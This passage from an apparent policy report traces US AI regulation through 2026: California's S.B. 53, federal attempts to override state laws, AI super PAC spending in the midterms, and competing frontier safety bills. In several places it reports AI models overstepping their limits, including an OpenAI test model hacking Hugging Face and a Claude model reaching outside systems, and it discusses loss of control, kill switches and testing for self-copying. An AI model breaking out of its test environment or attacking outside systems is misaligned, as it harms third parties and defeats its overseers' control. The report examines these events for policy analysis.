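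S.B. 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. New York's shorter deadline would not have closed the gap, because the state laws generally require actual harm before an incident counts, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. Wiener's 2025 concession on this point must have looked minor at the time, but it left California with no right to be told about the kind of event the law's supporters feared most.

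Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong and that he had worked to produce a "meaningful and impactful" bill that Newsom would sign. He added that the work was not finished.

On November 16 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack, which he described as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that every major AI laboratory faced it. Bonta accused the company of building agents without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). Under S.B. 1047, he could have cited a duty of reasonable care. S.B. 53 has no such duty, so a claim about weak safeguards has to rest on OpenAI's failure to follow its own framework, on misleading statements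 about risk, or on older and more general laws.

A public interest law nonprofit has also sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Only the attorney general can collect penalties under S.B. 53, so private plaintiffs need another legal basis for seeking money from OpenAI. If a court accepts one, the law could have more effect than its fines alone, because a company's published framework would become evidence in private lawsuits.

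The number of incidents companies have reported under California's law isn't public yet. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency services office's first anonymized summary is due to the legislature on January 1, 2027. California's technology department must recommend by the same date whether to change which developers the law covers. New York has no record of compliance yet because the RAISE Act also takes effect that day. Congress could still override both laws.

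## The attempts to override state laws and the 2026 elections

Since May 2025, officials in Washington have tried four times to override state AI laws or to pressure states into dropping them.

| Attempt | What it would do | Main backers | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | Halt most state AI regulation for ten years | Senator Ted Cruz, the White House, much of the industry | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
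| Annual defense bill, late 2025 | Replace state laws with a federal standard | House Republican leaders, President Trump | Congress left it out |
| Executive order, December 11, 2025 | Sue states and withhold some of their federal money | President Trump | The Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 4, 2026 | Override state laws on developing AI models for three years | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Congress had not passed it |

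### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. According to PBS, the moratorium's supporters argued that a patchwork of state and local laws was slowing the industry and making it harder to compete with China.

The budget bill suited the moratorium's supporters because the Senate could pass it by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium on June 5 as a condition on federal broadband grants. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes a ten-year pause tied to $500 million in new grants. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Transformer that the new money was "a fig leaf", but the Senate parliamentarian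 accepted the text.

The rewrite helped the moratorium get past the parliamentarian but gave its opponents a better argument. According to Axios (2025), they warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the whole $42 billion broadband program. This gave senators with no strong opinion about AI a reason to worry about the moratorium's effect on rural internet access.

State officials were the broadest group of opponents. Inside Privacy counted legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among them. They had their own powers to defend, and many states had already passed laws that the moratorium would have frozen. Most of these laws had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Tennessee's 2024 law, for example, protected musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

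Populist Republicans objected as well. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had voted for the House bill and later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. By June she was refusing to vote to give up states' rights for "the development of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Senator Josh Hawley said the provision "better be out".

### How the vote reached 99 to 1

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so four defectors could remove the moratorium if every Democrat joined them. The most important defector was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who changed her position twice. She opposed the moratorium, then agreed with Cruz on a compromise that cut it to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on child safety and artists' likenesses. But the exemption applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Advocacy groups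 said Tennessee could lose the protections Blackburn wanted to save because of this loophole.

Blackburn withdrew from the compromise on the evening of June 30. In a statement to MeriTalk, she said it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Parents whose children had died from online harms had also asked lawmakers to remove the provision. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) lists Blackburn, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins as sponsors of the amendment that removed it. The Senate voted at about 4:30 the next morning.

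The Senate opposed the moratorium less strongly than the margin suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that Cruz thought the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Blackburn was also open to preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy before it blocked state laws.

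Both private lobbying and public pressure contributed. Two senators negotiated the compromise privately, and the groups that found the loophole needed legal expertise more than public support. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, which reportedly annoyed the White House, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also criticized the moratorium in the *New York Times*. The parents and the governors objected publicly. The governors are hard to place in either category because they had political power that didn't depend on experts or protesters. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors".

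AI safety groups were part of this coalition, but their main concern probably didn't decide the vote. Neither California's S.B. 53 nor New York's RAISE Act was law yet. The opponents who persuaded Blackburn were defending children and musicians, and their success also left states able to pass laws on frontier models.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the defense bill. Congress passes one every year, so members often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. President Trump publicly called for one federal standard. Members of both parties objected again, and in early December the leaders gave up on adding preemption to the bill.

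Trump then acted alone. In an order on December 11, he told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened the states on that list with the loss of some broadband money. He asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state ones, but told them to exempt state laws on child safety and data centers. Those exemptions would have removed some of the objections that sank the moratorium.

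An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to ask a court to strike the law down, or it can make the law expensive for the state to keep. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

Colorado narrowed its AI law within weeks of the Justice Department joining the suit against it, which shows that the threat can work without a final ruling. The lawsuit wasn't the only reason for the change, since Colorado had already postponed the old law in 2025 and Governor Polis had doubts when he signed it. A state firmly committed to its law may be harder to deter, as New York was when it adopted the RAISE Act despite Trump's order.

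### A three-year override with federal rules attached

The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The Great American AI Act offered federal rules in exchange for blocking state rules. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft with two more members from each party.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI, so most child-safety laws would probably have survived, but laws on frontier models would not have. Trahan's office wrote that the bill would "federalize" the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, while state attorneys general would keep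 the power to enforce the federal version.

The draft would have imposed substantial duties of its own. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, much as they do in California, and explain how they manage risks from models they use internally. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day, whereas California's $1 million limit applies to each violation.

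Safety groups still opposed it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but didn't think the bill offered enough to justify stopping the states. They objected mostly to its effect on future laws. States could not have responded to new dangers from model development for three years, and the models might change a great deal in that time.

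Carson's group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, rather than relying on persuading her in private. Industry and labor groups also objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By December, Trahan was promoting a revised bill that left stronger state laws in place. The advertisements may have contributed to the change, but so may the AI incidents of that summer and the election.

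### Two networks of super PACs

The industry also tried to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, advocates light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

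A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support candidates who favor stronger safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit connected to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the donation on elections, and that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a nonprofit with money for its other work can ask other donors to pay for campaigns.

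The safety side was not obviously outspent. By late June, "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million, according to Transformer figures cited by Fortune (2026). By the end of the campaign, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent about $10 million of that on the general election and had just over $20 million left at the end.

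Many of the advertisements focused on subjects such as immigration and health care rather than AI, according to the news digest Political Bytes (2026). In Illinois, they praised Democrats for voting for the Affordable Care Act. The networks were spending because of AI, but they apparently thought the subject was a poor way to win votes.

CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported in the primaries had won, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. But a super PAC can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that super PACs from the AI and cryptocurrency industries won every race in which their candidate was a clear favorite, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

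### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He ran in the June 23, 2026 Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. It was the only race up to that point in which the two networks fought each other directly. Leading the Future said it favored AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

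Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, though Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies closer to $13 million. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, also pledged $3.5 million.

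Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its money may not have caused Bores's defeat. His supporters outspent his industry opponents, and Lasher was a former aide to Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a rejection of AI regulation.

Before the vote, Bores had warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. The $8 million might well discourage state legislators considering similar bills. But the campaign also made Bores nationally known, and he later said that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

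After New York, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger over data centers and AI itself. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

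### What voters were angry about

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), published two weeks later, counted 256 House seats for Democrats to 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

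In close races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, so these losses don't show that AI money hurt them.

Candidates from both parties talked about AI, but mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children who spend hours with chatbots. A resident with no opinion about training runs may still object to a power-hungry data center nearby, and local officials can refuse permission to build it. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits this anger with helping Democrats in key races.

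Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that it is rarely the headline issue. Both could be right, because an issue can come up in many campaigns without deciding many votes. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that candidates were not definitively winning or losing on AI alone.

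Polls show much broader support for regulation than the campaigns did. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. Seventy-four percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

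The 91 percent figure is weak evidence of which law Americans want. "Guardrails" could mean age limits on chatbots or a license to train a frontier model. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up by agreeing. California's polls on S.B. 1047 had already shown that support can shrink quickly when a question mentions fines for small companies. Someone who wants guardrails may also still choose a candidate because of taxes or abortion.

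Anger over data centers therefore helps rules on catastrophic risk only indirectly. It makes legislators less afraid of the industry and gives them a reason to learn about AI. But a frontier safety law doesn't lower anyone's electricity bill, and legislators can satisfy angry residents without passing one. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that in late September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

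The same anger has been more useful for protecting existing state laws. Parents and musicians helped stop the 2025 moratorium because it threatened laws they cared about, along with other state AI laws. Supporters of preemption have since written narrower proposals that don't affect child-safety laws. If parents and musicians are satisfied with such proposals, state laws on frontier AI will have fewer defenders.

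### Preemption after the midterms

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote. A bill that only blocks state laws is unlikely to get one. Preemption could still pass as part of a bargain in which Democrats accept some limits on the states in return for binding federal rules.

Democrats can't impose their own terms either, because they would need at least five Republican senators to pass most bills. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must also survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. By WilmerHale's count, overriding a veto would take votes from about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes these constraints will produce a modest law, but they could also produce no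 law, which would leave the state laws in place.

The industry's money will continue to influence any bargain. Amodei has said he will push for strong state and federal rules. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. His criticism applies to Anthropic's $20 million as well as to Leading the Future.

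Trump can keep suing states without the new Congress's help. His December 2025 order still directs the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws, and a court could strike one down whatever Democrats do.

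## Congress after the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI model that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a viral X post that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The next day, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached outside systems during a security test, its fourth such incident, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

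By early December, members of Congress had written several bills that would let the federal government block dangerous frontier models, but none has become law.

### Three senators and an unpublished bill

The bill that seemed most likely to pass was already under way when Coxon resigned. Its authors were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, who largely controlled what the Senate voted on; Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman who had tried to halt state AI laws in 2025; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz had not treated AI safety as urgent over the summer. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that he canceled a markup, a committee meeting to amend and vote on a bill, before the August recess to focus on child safety.

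Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Coxon's resignation "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Gold's sources thought the three senators had the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it within a week. The draft was not public, but AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending comments on it to Senate staff.

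Courtney Rozen of Reuters learned the bill's contents from Senate aides and lobbyists. The bill would have given developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. States could no longer have enforced their own laws on some of the same risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof of reasonable precautions and sent government auditors to test products.

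California's S.B. 1047 would also have imposed a duty of reasonable care, and companies had fought it partly for that reason. Two years after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, two senior Republican senators were negotiating over a similar national duty, along with a federal power to block models. No state has that power. But nobody outside the talks knew what "reasonable" would mean, and the senators had not agreed on how much power the government would get.

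They also disagreed about who should test the models. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether a model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cantwell took her concerns to X on September 9, as the talks were gaining attention.

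On the same day, OpenAI asked Congress for national safety regulation. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Congress should act before it adjourned and favor "meaningful action over policy perfection". OpenAI had already called for federal rules when it opposed S.B. 1047, and a national law could replace the state laws that companies disliked.

### The missed window

The House planned to meet for only one week before the November 3 elections, and the Senate for three. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before leaving, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had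 reached the House floor by September 17, Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

President Trump was a larger obstacle. He wrote on September 14 that fears of AI taking over the world were a "HOAX" and said existing powers were enough to regulate the companies, which suggested he would not sign a new law. But Thune told Axios that the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

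Other senators tried smaller or faster measures. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a bill requiring AI systems to have a "kill switch" controlled by the companies, not the government. He planned to seek unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without debate unless a senator objects. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably afterward too. In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had a bill requiring a kill switch that a person could activate.

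A kill switch is easy to explain and seems hard to oppose, but it does less than the name suggests. If the company controls the switch, someone there must notice that a model is misbehaving and then decide to turn off a product that earns money.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators expected none of these proposals to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

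On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that their talks had stalled. Cruz said that he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump.

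Democrats then began to publish their own plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that Cantwell released a framework on catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

### What the advocacy groups demanded

On September 16, while the Senate talks were still going, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. They set out three minimum demands for any federal law:

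- the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards;
- independent evaluators should have to examine models before companies deploy them, including inside the company;
- federal rules should be a floor that states can exceed.

The signatories included groups that work mainly on AI risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, who had lost his congressional primary in June, signed as an individual. So did Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns.

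The coalition resembled the one that had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Those groups had little in common and had only needed to agree that Congress should not block state laws, while the new coalition had the harder task of agreeing on what a frontier safety law should contain. Pause campaigners had struggled to find a common demand of this kind, and the coalition found one partly by leaving out a pause.

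The senators' bill only partly matched these demands. Government auditors could have met part of the second. A duty of care is binding, but it lets companies choose their precautions until an official or a court disagrees, so it falls short of standards that the government sets in advance. The override of state laws conflicted with the third demand. The groups therefore wanted more than just any bill before the election, and some of them might have opposed the only one that had a chance of passing.

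### Anthropic's draft and its dispute with the senators

In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and published it on October 16. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have assessed frontier models and reported imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could have asked a federal court to block a model only if the model created "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

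The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including S.B. 53, a California law Anthropic had supported a year earlier. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft could make dangerous models even harder to block. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that a weak law could also prevent Congress from passing a stronger one later. After these criticisms, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would update its language on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

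Calvin's worry is plausible because of the word "imminent". A model that can help design a pathogen may be dangerous for months before anyone tries to use it that way, and a court might not find the danger imminent until it was too late to stop the model from spreading. But a narrow test also protects companies from an administration that wants to punish them for other reasons. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, so it had some cause to worry about giving officials broad powers.

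About a week after the leak, the Senate talks seemed to have revived and then stopped again. Sources told Punchbowl that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold, according to the market news service Newsquawk. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks from its systems, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, which would have made it easier for the government to stop a company's conduct.

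If this account is right, Anthropic wanted the law to be stronger on disclosure and weaker on enforcement, much the same position it had taken on S.B. 53. Disclosure rules would also require relatively little change from Anthropic, since California already requires it to publish a safety framework. Its less open rivals would have to change more.

The report also suggests that one company could delay a bill that the majority leader supported. But its sources were anonymous and may have wanted to blame Anthropic for a failure with several causes. Cantwell's objections and Trump's reluctance would have remained even if the company had agreed to everything.

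The senators had probably not introduced a bill by early December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and the senators' bill was not among them.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The oldest of those three bills came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Seven weeks after releasing their June draft, the Great American AI Act, they had a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act.

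The U.S. House of Representatives' July text, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have created an under secretary of commerce for AI security and given that official 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. It would have divided developers into two tiers based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have had to publish a framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. These thresholds would have covered many start-ups that spend billions before they sell much, which can escape S.B. 53's heavier duties because its revenue threshold is higher. The proposal also revived the mandatory audits that Senator Wiener had removed from S.B. 53.

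Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have faced review by an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. It would have judged whether their precautions were good enough, not just whether they had followed their own plans. To get a license, the organization would have had to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain which tests it would use. It could have lost the license if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would have given verifiers a reason to report problems even when the developers, their customers, didn't want to hear about them.

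The standard for a safe enough model was less reassuring, because it required a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. This test would have let a model that might cure diseases carry a greater risk of mass death than a less useful one. Verifiers would also have had to estimate the chance of events that have never happened.

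The July text closed one gap that the Hugging Face attack had exposed in California's law by counting loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. But it did not define loss of control, so a company could still have argued that a model had escaped only from a test. The bill also covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the under secretary could raise that number but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have had to pass another law to cover them.

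Trahan's revised version keeps the independent verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models. Unlike the June draft, it leaves stronger state laws alone, which makes it easier for advocates of state laws to support. It has no binding federal safety standards. It also no longer has a Republican sponsor, since Obernolte has not formally joined it, but he and Trahan are still talking.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE compared

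Two other proposals appeared in the same week as the Transformer comparison by Hashim and colleagues. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act. Three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which they had outlined on November 19.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organizations | The government could block a dangerous model |
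| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organizations | The developer would need approval before any release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt |

All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. A year earlier, the House leadership and the president had both been trying to override those laws.

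FRONTIER would let a company release its model unless the government stepped in, while MONITOR would make the company wait for permission. Officials who were slow, understaffed or reluctant to act would leave a dangerous model on the market under FRONTIER but keep a harmless one off it under MONITOR. A licensing system like MONITOR's also gives the government more room to favor some companies over others.

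Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest. Its evaluators would test a model against government standards both before the company used it internally and before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Depending on how the final text defines that liability, a company in Hugging Face's position might be able to recover its losses without showing that the developer had been careless.

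SAFE would also let the US government's testing center, CAISI, require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in development, so CAISI could forbid a company from handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. No other bill in the comparison goes that far. ControlAI and PauseAI want much stricter limits, but this provision is the closest a bipartisan federal proposal has come to addressing their concerns about the pace of development.

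Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states and said it would include civil penalties. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, stressed that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Keeping state powers may give a Republican from a state that wants to write its own AI rules a reason to support a federal bill.

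The biggest problem with SAFE is how late most of it would start. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, they would start in fall 2028, just before a presidential election. Any regulations the department finished that late would be exposed to quick repeal under the Congressional Review Act. The July version of FRONTIER was faster, with the first frameworks and audits due after a year.

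### What moved legislators

Coxon's resignation changed the mood in Congress faster than the Hugging Face attack had. Cruz spent part of the summer on child safety, but within days of the resignation Thune was publicly promising guardrails. The resignation also made senators hurry with a bill they had already begun, a draft of which was circulating when Semafor reported on it a day or so later. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, therefore overstates the effect in describing the bill as largely motivated by the resignation.

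It probably had this effect because the incidents had made the warning believable. When Kokotajlo and others left OpenAI in 2024 with similar concerns, no comparable rush of bills followed. By September 2026, Coxon's readers could connect the warning to real attacks. The comparison is imperfect because AI models were also much more capable than in 2024, and an election was close.

Legislators mostly cited the incidents to justify their bills. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that agents hacking public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Jacobs mentioned models that break out of test environments and attack other companies. Incidents may be easier to cite than one researcher's opinion, but these also suggested particular remedies, such as testing models before a company uses them internally.

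The incidents and the resignation explain only part of what is in the bills. The July version of FRONTIER, released seven weeks before Coxon resigned, already included audits and licensed verifiers and counted loss of control as a critical safety incident. Its drafters had been working on federal AI rules since at least the spring and probably wrote most of the text before the Hugging Face attack became public. Bills like this were ready in September because members and their staff had done slow technical work when few voters were paying attention.

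Organized campaigns are more likely to have affected the terms, especially how they treated state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had advertised against the June draft's override of state laws, also signed the September letter, and Anthropic promised to revise its own draft after advocates publicly criticized it. But the midterm results also made an override harder to pass, so the campaigners can claim only part of the credit.

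The companies' requests had mixed effects. OpenAI's call for regulation and a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development made it harder to dismiss safety rules as the work of people who hate technology. But Trump asked in his "hoax" post when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. Although Anthropic wanted a law, its private objections reportedly delayed the bill closest to introduction.

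Despite this pressure, no frontier safety bill reached the president's desk. Johnson could keep a bill off the House floor, and Trump could veto it, whatever Coxon or the coalition did. Any bill that has not passed will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Thune and Cruz will then lose control of the Senate's agenda. Cantwell, who wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, is in line to take over Cruz's committee.

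## The company pledges of 2023 and 2024

Three years before Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar negotiated over a federal law, the Biden administration asked AI companies to promise some of the same precautions. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments. The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made narrower promises about severe risks.

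### Eight promises to the White House

The companies promised to:

1. test new models for dangerous abilities, using their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognize AI-generated sound and images;
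6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what people should use them for;
7. research social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the pledges were fairly concrete. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists dangers that testers should look for, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Other pledges were so loose that almost any company could say it had kept them. In the seventh, for instance, companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy.

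Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies also hadn't said how test results would affect whether they released a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its pledge.

The companies set no dates for carrying out the commitments, and the White House assigned no one to check whether they did. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues.

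A year later, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early sign of that ability.

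### What outsiders could confirm

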